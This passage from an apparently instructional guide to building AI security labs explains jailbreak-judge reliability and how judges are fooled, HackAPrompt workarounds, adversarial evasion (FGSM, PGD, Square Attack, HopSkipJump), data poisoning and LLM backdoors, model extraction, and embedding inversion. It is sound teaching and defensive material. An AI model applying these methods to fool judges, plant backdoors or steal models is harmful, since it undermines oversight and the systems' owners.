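*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends publishing a judge's precision and recall and correcting the attack success rate for precision. Correcting for precision alone can make the rate less accurate, because it removes false passes but does not add back missed successes. It would lower the stricter judge's rate from 38 to 34 per cent, further from the human figure of 48. Dividing the corrected rate by recall accounts for the missed successes.

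These corrections work only if the judge makes similar errors on new material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that performed well on ordinary harmful text could become unreliable on the distorted answers that some attacks produce. Their performance depended on the combination of attack and target, so a judge that works for one lab may fail in another.

A model that judges attempts can itself be attacked. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers and then tested whether the judges could be fooled. Superficial changes fooled a specially trained classifier at most 6.7 per cent of the time, but a white-box attack made it reverse 21 of 30 confident and correct verdicts that an answer was harmful. Learners would want the opposite error, in which the judge calls a harmless answer harmful and gives them a pass they hadn't earned.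 They might well try to cause it, since the course teaches them to deceive models.

For graded exercises, checking for a secret string and saving the transcript seems best wherever the objective allows it, because an instructor can settle disputes by reading the conversation. A judging model is more useful for quick feedback during practice, where a wrong verdict does less harm.

### Making a lab harder without changing the objective

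In every HackAPrompt challenge, players tried to make the model output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers varied the difficulty by banning certain words, changing where the player's text appeared among the instructions, and adding worked examples of the chatbot's proper task. One challenge put a backslash before every character of the player's input, which made it hard for the model to read. Players got around this by writing in Chinese, which fits more meaning into each character. Another challenge accepted only emoji, and nobody solved it.

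Microsoft's labs repeat several objectives at two or three levels of difficulty, sometimes adding input and output filters, or guardrails, to make them harder. Each SANS lab has a hard mode. When the objective stays the same and an attack that worked at the easy level fails at the next, the added defence is the likely reason, so the learner can concentrate on it.

Instructors can also deduct points for each attempt. In the contest that Debenedetti and colleagues ran, a successful attack on a defence earned 1,050 points minus 50 for every chat the team had opened with it, before bonuses and other adjustments. A team that succeeded in its first chat got 1,000, and one that needed 21 got nothing. Attackers could practise without limit beforehand on the same defences with different secrets, so the scoring rewarded teams for preparing their attacks in advance rather than making repeated scored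 attempts.

Designers can easily misjudge how hard a lab will be. Schulhoff and colleagues believed their prompts were robust, but players solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Players also considered the eighth challenge easy because it lacked the word filters of the seventh and ninth. A lab can also become too hard if its chatbot refuses every request, which would make it secure but useless. To prevent this, Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether each defended chatbot could still do ordinary tasks, and accepted only 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

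### Why these labs are harder to maintain

In a conventional lab, an attack on an old web server with a known flaw should still work years later if the instructor keeps a copy of the server. Attacks on a language model are less dependable because the model chooses its words partly at random. HackAPrompt's organisers found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time. They reran every submission with the models' randomness set as low as possible, which makes scoring fairer but the test conditions less like those of a real product.

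A learner whose attack works 30 per cent of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. An instructor who wants evidence that an attack is reliable could require at least three successes in five attempts, which this learner would achieve only about 16 per cent of the time. More attempts also mean more requests to the model, which cost money. Debenedetti and colleagues gave each team $20 in credit.

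Rate limits are another constraint. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes an entry in AIxCC, a competition between automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The entry needed more than Anthropic's standard limits, which included 200,000 input tokens a minute, and the organisers negotiated a more than fourfold increase. If each message in a lab came with 4,000 tokens of context, a class of 30 sharing the standard limit could send 50 messages a minute, or fewer than two each. That might be enough for people typing by hand, but a single learner with an automated tool could use up the whole limit.

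Providers also withdraw hosted models. In September 2025, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum told a customer that every request to the 20 March version of a speech-transcription model would return an error after 15 October (Purilla, 2025). Microsoft hadn't yet released a replacement. The Playground Labs require a particular model, text-embedding-ada-002, to turn text into embeddings, so someone will have to adapt the labs if Microsoft withdraws it.

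Replacing a model can break the surrounding software too. Microsoft (2025) found that its testing software failed with OpenAI's o1 because o1 didn't accept a setting that the software sent by default. DeepSeek's model on Azure rejected other settings that OpenAI's models accepted. Microsoft then changed the software to send most optional settings only when a user asks for them.

Errors like these are obvious, but the effects of a provider's model update are harder to notice. The lab still runs, but the attack in the instructor's solution may no longer work, or a difficult exercise may become easy. Instructors therefore have to retest their solutions before each class, running each one several times because the outputs are random. They could avoid surprise updates by keeping their own copy of a model with downloadable parameters. But they would need the hardware to run it, and after a year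 or two their learners would be practising on a much older model than the ones they will have to test at work.

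## Exercises that make a model decide wrongly: evasion and poisoning

Labs on classifiers avoid most of these maintenance problems because learners can train a small model and save it. An attack that worked last year will work again on the same saved parameters, and the models are simple enough for learners to check the arithmetic. Learners change a model's input in evasion labs and its training data in poisoning labs.

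### The fast gradient sign method

Evasion labs often begin with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced for attacks on image classifiers. The attacker has white-box access to the model and wants it to misclassify an image that still looks the same to a person. FGSM changes every pixel's value by ε, the largest change allowed, in the direction that raises the loss.

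To derive it, let δ be the change to the input x. For small changes, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to feature i. Each term involves only one feature, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If δᵢ must stay between −ε and ε, the best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives the attack in one line:

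x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker needs only the sign of each gradient, and one gradient computation supplies them all.

In this example, a classifier flags any input with a score of zero or more. The score is 2a − b + 0.5c − 1, where 2, −1 and 0.5 are the weights of the three features a, b and c, and the constant −1 is the bias. The input (1, 1, 2) scores 2 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the classifier flags it. The formula from the spam filter, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns this score into a probability of 0.73.

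The loss, −ln p, has a gradient of −(1 − p) times the weights, or (−0.54, 0.27, −0.13). The attacker therefore lowers a, raises b and lowers c, moving each feature against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.4, the input becomes (0.6, 1.4, 1.6). The score falls to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, so the input gets through.

A step of ε lowers the score by 3.5ε, because the weights' absolute values sum to 3.5. No other change within the same limit can lower it further, because every feature already contributes as much as it can. To bring the score from 1 to 0, ε must be at least 1/3.5, or about 0.286. With any smaller ε, the input stays flagged whatever direction the attacker chooses.

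Random noise of the same size is a good control. Of the eight ways to move all three features by 0.4, only one crosses the boundary, and another lands exactly on it. FGSM's advantage over noise grows with the number of features. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An FGSM step of 0.05 lowers the score by 3.9, while random steps of that size mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 0.14.

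Goodfellow and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that even a linear model can have this weakness if it has many inputs whose small effects add up. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. The error rate rose to 99 per cent after FGSM changed each pixel by a quarter of its full range. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. A neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

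### Projected gradient descent

FGSM gives the exact answer for the toy classifier because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a neural network, the signs can change as the input moves, so one large step may go in a direction that soon stops helping. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

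Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM with a smaller step, α, and computes a new gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)))

Π stands for the projection, which moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. If the feature a starts at 1 and ε is 0.3, two steps of 0.2 would lower it to 0.6, and the projection would return it to 0.7.

An attacker can also run PGD from several random starting points within the limit and keep the best result. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports runs from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images with very similar losses. This suggests that PGD rarely misses a much better attack of the same kind, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

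On the toy classifier, PGD ends up exactly where FGSM does, so learners who only tried that case would see no reason for the extra steps. On real networks the difference can be large. Vakanski (2024), in *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives these accuracies for image classifiers in the opening lecture of the Idaho course:

| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | ImageNet (photographs) |
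|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4% | 94.8% | 74.5% |
| FGSM | 54% | 15% | 1% |
| PGD | 9% | 8% | 0% |

The lecture doesn't give the limit on the change for each result, and accuracy under attack means little without it. In an earlier lab, the University of Idaho's *Assignment 1*, learners had to vary the limit themselves. They used FGSM with limits from 1/255 to 20/255 of the pixel range to try to make a network classify 249 test images of churches as petrol pumps. The attack is targeted, so the step lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The assignment also includes a plot of accuracy against the size of the change, which is more informative than a single success rate because it shows how much change the attack needs.

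Commercial labs teach similar methods. Hack The Box's *Discover gradient-based adversarial attacks in new Academy Module* lists FGSM, its repeated form and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary and pushes the input just past it. For the toy input, DeepFool would change a by −0.38, b by 0.19 and c by −0.10. The straight-line distance is 0.44, shorter than the 0.49 of the smallest FGSM step, but DeepFool moves a further than FGSM would need to. Which attack makes the smallest change therefore depends on how distance is measured, so learners should report which measure they used.

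Learners who have never trained a model can start with *Hands-On Adversarial AI* (Tirmazi and Tirmazi, 2025), a free set of materials that requires Python, first-year calculus and introductory probability. Learners first study attacks on hash functions, then build a neural network, and then move on to FGSM and PGD.

### Testing a defence against evasion

The defence that learners most often try is adversarial training, in which they attack their own training examples and train the model to give the altered versions the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

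min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the worst permitted change to each input. The defender solves the outer one by choosing parameters that keep even that loss low.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network against FGSM and cut its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The test used the same weak attack as the training, so a learner who repeats it may overestimate the defence. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and then tested with a range of attacks. Under the strongest of them, their best digit classifier kept more than 89 per cent accuracy, but their CIFAR-10 classifier kept only 46 per cent. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, by 3 to 7 per cent according to Vakanski's lecture, depending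 on the size of the changes used in training.

A defence can also hide the gradient without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking. If the owner of the toy classifier rounds every probability to 0 or 1, small changes to the input usually leave the output the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so FGSM has no direction to follow. But the classifier makes the same mistakes as before, and still misclassifies the input (0.6, 1.4, 1.6).

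*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers attacked a digit classifier that Mądry's team had trained to resist small changes to every pixel, but they limited the total straight-line distance of the change rather than the change to each pixel. After one run of PGD, the model's apparent accuracy was 69.2 per cent. With 100 random restarts it fell to 36.0 per cent, and an attack that uses no gradients reduced it to 2.4 per cent. The model wasn't trained for this kind of change, so the result doesn't refute the original claim, but it shows why learners should test a defence with many restarts and at least one gradient-free attack.

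### Attacks that use only scores or labels

An attacker with black-box access can't compute a gradient directly and sees either a score for each class or only the winning label. The toy classifier is still easy to attack if it returns scores. The learner queries the original input, raises a, b and c slightly one at a time, and works out all three weights from the four answers. The same method would be impractical for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values and would need a query for each one to estimate a single gradient.

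Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues developed, does not use the gradient. It first covers the image with faint vertical stripes. Then it picks a square at random, changes the colours inside it as far as the limit allows, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. With a limit of 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, almost every attack on three ImageNet classifiers succeeded, and the successful attacks took an average of 31, 73 and 197 queries on the three models.

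A learner who sees only labels gets less information from each query. Most small changes leave the label as it was, so the learner can't tell whether they helped. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) addresses this by querying near the boundary between two classes, where a small change can switch the label. The attack starts with a badly distorted image that the model already misclassifies. It then uses binary search between this image and the original to find a point very close to the boundary. It queries many points around that one and uses their labels to estimate the gradient's direction. It steps in that direction, searches for the boundary again, and repeats, which usually brings the altered image closer to the original.

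Both teams tested a 50-layer network on ImageNet but used different sets of images, so their results are only roughly comparable. These figures are for attacks that succeed if the model outputs any wrong class.

| What the attacker sees | Queries per image | Largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (Square Attack) | 11 (median) | At most 0.05 |
| Labels only (HopSkipJumpAttack) | 1,000 | 0.057 (median) |
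| Labels only (HopSkipJumpAttack) | 5,000 | 0.017 (median) |
| Labels only (HopSkipJumpAttack) | 20,000 | 0.007 (median) |

If the model's scores are hidden, an attacker therefore needs roughly a hundred times as many queries to find a change of about 0.05. Forcing the model to choose a particular wrong class takes even more. With labels only, the median change for such an attack was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

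In these labs, learners should record the number of queries as well as the success rate. They can then try the obvious defences of returning only labels, limiting the number of queries, or blocking accounts that send many nearly identical inputs. A rate limit alone may not stop an attack on a single image. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would have taken about 11 minutes. They argue that such limits prevent large-scale attacks by methods that need many queries, and that a provider might also treat a burst of similar queries as fraud. A notebook has no fraud detection and doesn't charge for queries, so it can make a slow, conspicuous attack look easy.

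Some attacks can be prepared without querying the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it, and sends them to the target in the hope that the two models share a weakness. PandaSt0rm covers this transfer attack in *AI Evasion*, an introductory Hack The Box module. Transfer often works, but less reliably than a direct attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested examples made for their undefended network on their adversarially trained one, the error rate was 19.6 per cent. Examples made for the trained network gave an error rate of 40.9 per cent on the undefended one.

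### Files that must still run

An attacker can save an altered list of pixel values as an image, but an altered list of software features may not correspond to any working program. If a, b and c count things in a program, such as the permissions it requests, then no program matches the FGSM result (0.6, 1.4, 1.6), because counts are whole numbers. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish between feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier works with, and problem space, which contains the actual files.

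Suppose the attacker can add code to the program but not remove any, because removal could break it. Raising a or c would increase the score, so only raising b helps. Adding one b brings the score to 0, which the classifier still flags, and adding two brings it to −1. But the code that adds one b might also add one c. Each addition would then lower the score by only 0.5, so the attacker would need three. Pierazzi and colleagues call unintended changes like the extra c side-effect features.

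They set out four things an attacker has to specify: the changes the attacker can make, the behaviour the file must keep, how the file must look to a person inspecting it, and which ordinary clean-up steps the attack must survive. Earlier malware attacks often neglected at least one of these. One added entries to an Android app's list of permissions, which a simple check for unused permissions could remove. Another may have changed what the programs did, which could explain why many failed to run properly.

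Pierazzi and colleagues avoided these problems by automatically transplanting code into malicious apps. In tests with about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded a well-known research classifier and a hardened version of it. Generating each modified app took a few minutes on average. The result is several years old, and we can't infer from it how current commercial scanners would do, but it shows that attackers can evade a classifier even when the modified file must still work.

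Spam has similar constraints. The message must still be readable, its link must work, and the recipient must want to click. The toy spam message needed only two extra uses of "meeting". Fifty would lower the score much further but might make the recipient suspicious.

Learners in a malware lab should therefore count only the files that evade the classifier and, when tested, still work as they originally did. An instructor can use a harmless program for this, because the classifier makes the same mistake. As a defence, learners can strip out unused permissions and code before classification, then see how many attacks still work. The toy case understates the attacker's options, because it offers only one useful feature to add and a real classifier may have thousands. It also makes the side effects far easier to predict than they would be in practice.

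### Label flipping

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker gives some training examples the wrong label but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. For example, a classifier might compute the average of each class and assign a new input to the class with the nearer average. If its training data has nine points at 0, labelled A, and nine at 10, labelled B, the averages are 0 and 10, and the boundary is at 5.

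The attacker adds three points at 10 with the label A. The average of A is now (9 × 0 + 3 × 10)/12 = 2.5, and the boundary moves to (2.5 + 10)/2 = 6.25. An input at 6 is now classified as A instead of B. Relabeling three existing B points as A would have the same effect, because the remaining six B points would still average 10.

Only inputs between 5 and 6.25 change class, so if the test data consists of points at 0 and 10, the poisoned classifier gets them all right. Learners therefore need to measure accuracy on clean data and, separately, the error rate on the inputs the attacker cares about. Hack The Box's *Master AI data attacks with a new course* likewise lists poisoning that lowers overall accuracy separately from poisoning that causes particular misclassifications.

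Learners can try two simple defences on this case. The first is to remove points far from their class average, which works because the false A points are 7.5 from the average and the genuine ones only 2.5. The second is to replace the average with the median, the middle value. The median of A stays at 0, and the boundary at 5, until the attacker has added as many false points as there are genuine ones.

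Neither defence works as neatly on real data. Each toy class is a single spot, so anything elsewhere looks suspicious. In a collection of real emails, a filter for unusual examples would also remove odd but legitimate messages, making the classifier worse at recognising them.

### Clean-label poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who flips labels risks being caught if someone checks them. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies examples with correct labels. In the toy case, three new points at 4 do belong to A, but they raise its average to 1 and move the boundary to 5.5. An input at 5.4 changes class, although a reviewer who checked every label would find no mistake. The effect is smaller than with false labels. An attacker can also alter an image so slightly that people would still give it the same label, while the model learns something different from it.

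Li's *Data Poisoning & Backdoor Attacks* devotes 30 minutes of a session of about two and a half hours to comparing clean-label and "dirty-label" attacks. Learners then implement backdoors in image classifiers and evaluate ways to detect them. Checking labels does not reveal clean-label poisoning, so learners have to look for unusual inputs or unusual activity inside the model when it processes them.

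A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. In SecML-Torch's *Poisoning Attacks*, a practical notebook, learners add a pattern to some training images and change their labels to the class they want, so the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 8 Poisoning Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies people correctly unless they wear a certain pair of glasses, in which case it identifies them as an administrator.

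An attacker can put a backdoor in the toy classifier if each point has a second number, which is 12 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker adds three points at (10, 12) with the label A. A's average becomes (2.5, 3), while B's is (10, 0). An input at (10, 12) is now labelled A because it is slightly closer to A's average (squared distance 137.25) than to B's (144). An ordinary input at (6, 0) is still labelled B, whereas the label-flipping attack would have moved it to A.

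The trigger in this example has to be large because the classifier gives both numbers equal weight. A value of 11 would fail. A neural network can learn to give a small patch far more weight than the rest of the picture, so a real trigger can be much less obvious than this one.

Learners measure accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger. Vakanski's lecture describes an attack that left a model classifying about 76 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 3 per cent of those with the trigger. Testing patterns that resemble the trigger is also useful, because people would soon notice a backdoor that responds to many ordinary images. If learners find the poisoned examples, they can relabel them correctly or delete them, then retrain the model and measure again.

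Where the attacker gets access also affects which defences are possible. Vakanski lists several routes, including public data, outsourced training and changes to a model after deployment. Makers of malware classifiers are exposed through their data because they often collect samples from public repositories and honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers. If the attacker instead supplies a finished model, the buyer may be able to examine only the model, not the training data.

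### How much poisoned data a large model needs

The class-average example suggests that large datasets are safer. With 900 points in each class, the same three false points would move the boundary only from 5 to about 5.02, and the attacker would need 300 to move it to 6.25. Language-model researchers used to assume something similar and measured poison as a percentage of the training data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250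 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

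The team got similar results when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and used a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, both there and in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. In the fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

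A neural network can apparently learn a rare pattern from a few hundred examples without changing how it treats everything else, but the class-average classifier can't, because every clean point in A pulls the average back. The classifier is therefore useful for introducing label flipping, but it gives a poor idea of how much data a backdoor needs.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one, such as an agent misusing its tools in certain situations, might require more examples. Current flagship models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that normally follows, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. An attacker would also have to get the documents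 into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, but they didn't attempt this.

Few courses could afford to train a language model from scratch. The German trigger would suit a fine-tuning lab, though, because it is harmless and a program can easily check the answer's language. Learners could keep the number of poisoned examples fixed, add more clean ones, and see whether the attack success rate falls. As a defence, they could continue training on clean data alone. When Souly and colleagues did this, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

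## Exercises that recover a model or its training data: extraction, inversion and membership inference

Evasion and poisoning make a model give wrong answers. In labs on extraction, inversion and membership inference, learners use a model's ordinary answers to work out something its owner wants to keep secret, either its parameters or the data it learned from. (Getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions is a separate exercise, because those are neither parameters nor training data.)

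### Solving for a model's parameters

The easiest model to extract is a logistic model, which turns a weighted score s into a probability p, as the toy spam filter does. Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse that step:

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the model has d features and a bias β, each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β = s

The attacker chose the inputs and has calculated s, so only the d weights and the bias are unknown. There is exactly one solution if the attacker has d + 1 independent equations, but with fewer, infinitely many models would fit the answers.

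Suppose a model with two features returns these probabilities:

| Input | Probability | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | The bias is −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | The first weight is 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | The second weight is −2 − (−1) = −1 |

Three queries recover the whole model, whose score is 2a − b − 1. Any three inputs would work as long as they aren't on one line. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), for example, would leave the second weight unknown.

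In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked services that Amazon and BigML sold at the time. They trained the target models in their own accounts, so they had the right to attack them and could check the results. This is also a good design for a lab. Extracting their two-class logistic models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The number of queries depends on the number of features in the model, not the amount of training data.

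Commercial services can complicate the calculation. Amazon sorted numeric features into bins before passing them to the model, so the team first had to find the bin edges by looking for input values where the output jumped. Extracting a model with two features took 278 queries instead of three and cost three cents in total.

### Rounded answers, labels and query limits

If the service rounds its answers to two decimal places, the three probabilities become 0.27, 0.73 and 0.12. The attacker then calculates a bias of −0.99 and weights of 1.99 and −1.00, which are almost as accurate as those calculated without rounding. With one decimal place, the results are −0.85, 1.69 and −1.35, and the copy starts to make mistakes. For example, it gives the input (1.2, 1) a score of −0.16 and does not flag it, whereas the real model gives it 0.4 and does.

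Rounding causes the largest errors when probabilities are near 0 or 1. A probability of 0.999 rounds to 1.00, which would correspond to an infinite score. Learners can reduce these errors by choosing inputs with middling probabilities and fitting the weights to more answers than they need. Repeating a query wouldn't help, since the service would round the answer the same way each time. When Tramèr and colleagues tested models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

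An attacker who sees only labels can look for the boundary between the classes. The toy model flags (1, 0) but not (0, 0), so the boundary lies between them, and a binary search of about ten queries finds it at a = 0.5. A second search with b = 1 finds it at a = 1. The line through those two points is 2a − b − 1 = 0, which gives the attacker a copy that labels every input correctly. But 4a − 2b − 2 = 0 describes the same line, so the attacker can't tell from the labels how large the weights are or what probabilities the model would return.

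The average numbers of queries in the 2016 tests show what hiding the probabilities achieves:

| Target | Answers the attacker sees | Queries | Tested inputs on which copy and target agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, two classes | Probabilities | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic model, two classes | Labels | 827 | Over 99% |
| Logistic model, several classes | Probabilities | 260 | 100% |
| Logistic model, several classes | Labels | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
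| Small neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Labels | 108,200 | About 99% |

A limit of 1,000 queries a day would not stop an attack that needs 41, but it would make the last attack in the table take more than 100 days unless the attacker opened several accounts. Query limits are therefore most useful when the service also withholds probabilities, though some customers legitimately need those probabilities.

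### Training a substitute

A neural network's answers don't give linear equations, so there is no formula for its parameters. Learners instead train a substitute, a model of their own that imitates the target. They send the target a set of inputs, record its answers, and train the substitute to give the same ones. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues call adaptive retraining, learners then find inputs about which the substitute is least certain, query the target on those, and train again. Adaptive retraining worked best for the logistic models, but for neural networks it was little better than choosing inputs at random.

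Learners should judge a substitute by how often it agrees with the target on new inputs rather than by its accuracy, because a substitute could be more accurate than the target and still be a poor copy. The rate of agreement also depends on which inputs are tested. After 1,112 queries, one copy of a neural network agreed with its target on 98.2 per cent of realistic inputs but only 94.3 per cent of random ones. The second figure would matter more to an attacker who plans to send unusual inputs.

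A rough copy of the target model can be enough for a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and others in which a substitute that agreed with its target about 80 per cent of the time was sufficient.

SANS also covers "weight extraction" from leaked logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities. These scores give an attacker much more information than text does, but copying a whole language model by the 2016 method would still be impractical. Copying the small network in those tests almost perfectly took 11,125 queries, or five for each of its 2,225 parameters. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would take five billion queries. A learner who trains a substitute for a language model is therefore likely to copy how it behaves on a narrow task, such as sorting support requests.

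### Model inversion and the average face

In a model inversion lab, learners search for an input that the model scores highly for a chosen class. They start with a blank or random input and follow the gradient, changing the input slightly at each step until the class's probability stops rising. This is similar to evasion, except that the result doesn't have to stay close to an original input. With black-box access, learners have to estimate the gradient from many queries.

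Suppose both features of the toy model must lie between 0 and 1. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the probability is 0.38, raises the first feature and lowers the second until it reaches (1, 0), where the probability is 0.73. The search ends there because the first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the result is the input that the model scores highest for the class, and it may not match anyone's record in the training data.

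The result can look much more alarming with face recognition. Tramèr and colleagues repeated an attack by Fredrikson and others on a model trained to recognise 40 people, and reconstructed recognisable faces. But each class in that model was one person, so the typical input for a class looked like that person. If the class were "has diabetes", the same search would produce a typical diabetic patient, who may not be a real person. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes inversion as recovering aggregate details of a class, and reserves "training data extraction" for attacks that recover individual examples.

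In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues got both kinds of result from a type of model that uses some of its training examples directly in its calculations. When the model used 20 handwritten digits, solving for its parameters revealed information about the individual digits. When it used 1,257 digits and they solved for only ten, the recovered images resembled the average of each class.

Learners can check whether a reconstruction exposes a particular training record by comparing it with the training images and with other images of the same class that the model never saw. If it is equally close to both, the attack has revealed only what the class looks like.

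The face experiment also shows why an attacker might combine extraction and inversion. Reconstructing one face with black-box access took about 20,600 queries, so all 40 would have taken around 800,000. The team instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then inverted the copy on their own computer. The results looked the same. For a single face, the direct attack would have needed fewer queries.

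### Recovering text from embeddings

The embedding inversion taught in OffSec's *Advanced AI Red Teaming (AI-300)* is more relevant to current products. A company that uses RAG usually stores an embedding of each document in a vector database so that software can search by meaning. Some companies assume that embeddings can't be turned back into text, and so protect them less carefully than the documents.

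*ALGEN* (2025) lists three ways an attacker might obtain stored embeddings. A user could collect far too many through an interface meant for ordinary queries, an attacker could compromise an AI agent's connection to the database, or an insider could configure the database badly. The attacker also needs to know which embedding model the company used and be able to run it, which is easy if the model is a commercial service.

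The best-known attack, vec2text, uses two trained models. The first produces an initial guess at the text from the stolen embedding. The attacker then runs the guess through the company's embedding model and compares the result with the stolen embedding. The second model uses the difference to revise the guess. The attacker repeats the comparison and revision until the two embeddings stop getting closer or a set number of rounds is complete.

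In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested vec2text on several kinds of text, using 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. They allowed up to five revisions and counted a text as recovered if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts recovered | General prompts recovered |
|---|---|---|
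| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral, mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts were questions and instructions, not medical records, and many may have been easy to recover because they used stock phrases. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which would usually matter more than the exact wording. In 2023, vec2text recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly in its best result, but with different data and settings, so the new figures don't mean embeddings have become safer.

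Training the two attack models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five professional graphics cards, so learners would need ready-made models. Newer methods reduce this work. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes an attack that doesn't need a separate model for each type of embedding, and reports that it leaked sensitive information from more than 80 per cent of a set of Enron's emails. That measure is looser than an exact match, so the figure isn't comparable with exact-match results.

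Learners can also test defences. Adding random noise to the embeddings makes vec2text less effective, but we expect that enough noise would also make the company's own searches worse. Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by normalising each embedding (dividing it by its length). For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by a secret 7 gives (21, 28), which has length 35 and also normalises to (0.6, 0.8).

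In a lab, an instructor could fill a database with invented customer notes and award points for each name, date or account number that learners recover. Learners would then get no credit for stock phrases that the attack model could have guessed.

### Membership inference from the loss

Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training data, but that alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the data learns that person's diagnosis.

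Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game that also works well as a lab. The instructor trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the learner a record from the training data or a new one from the same source. The learner has to say which it is. Because the sample is random, the only difference between the two groups of records is that the model trained on one of them.

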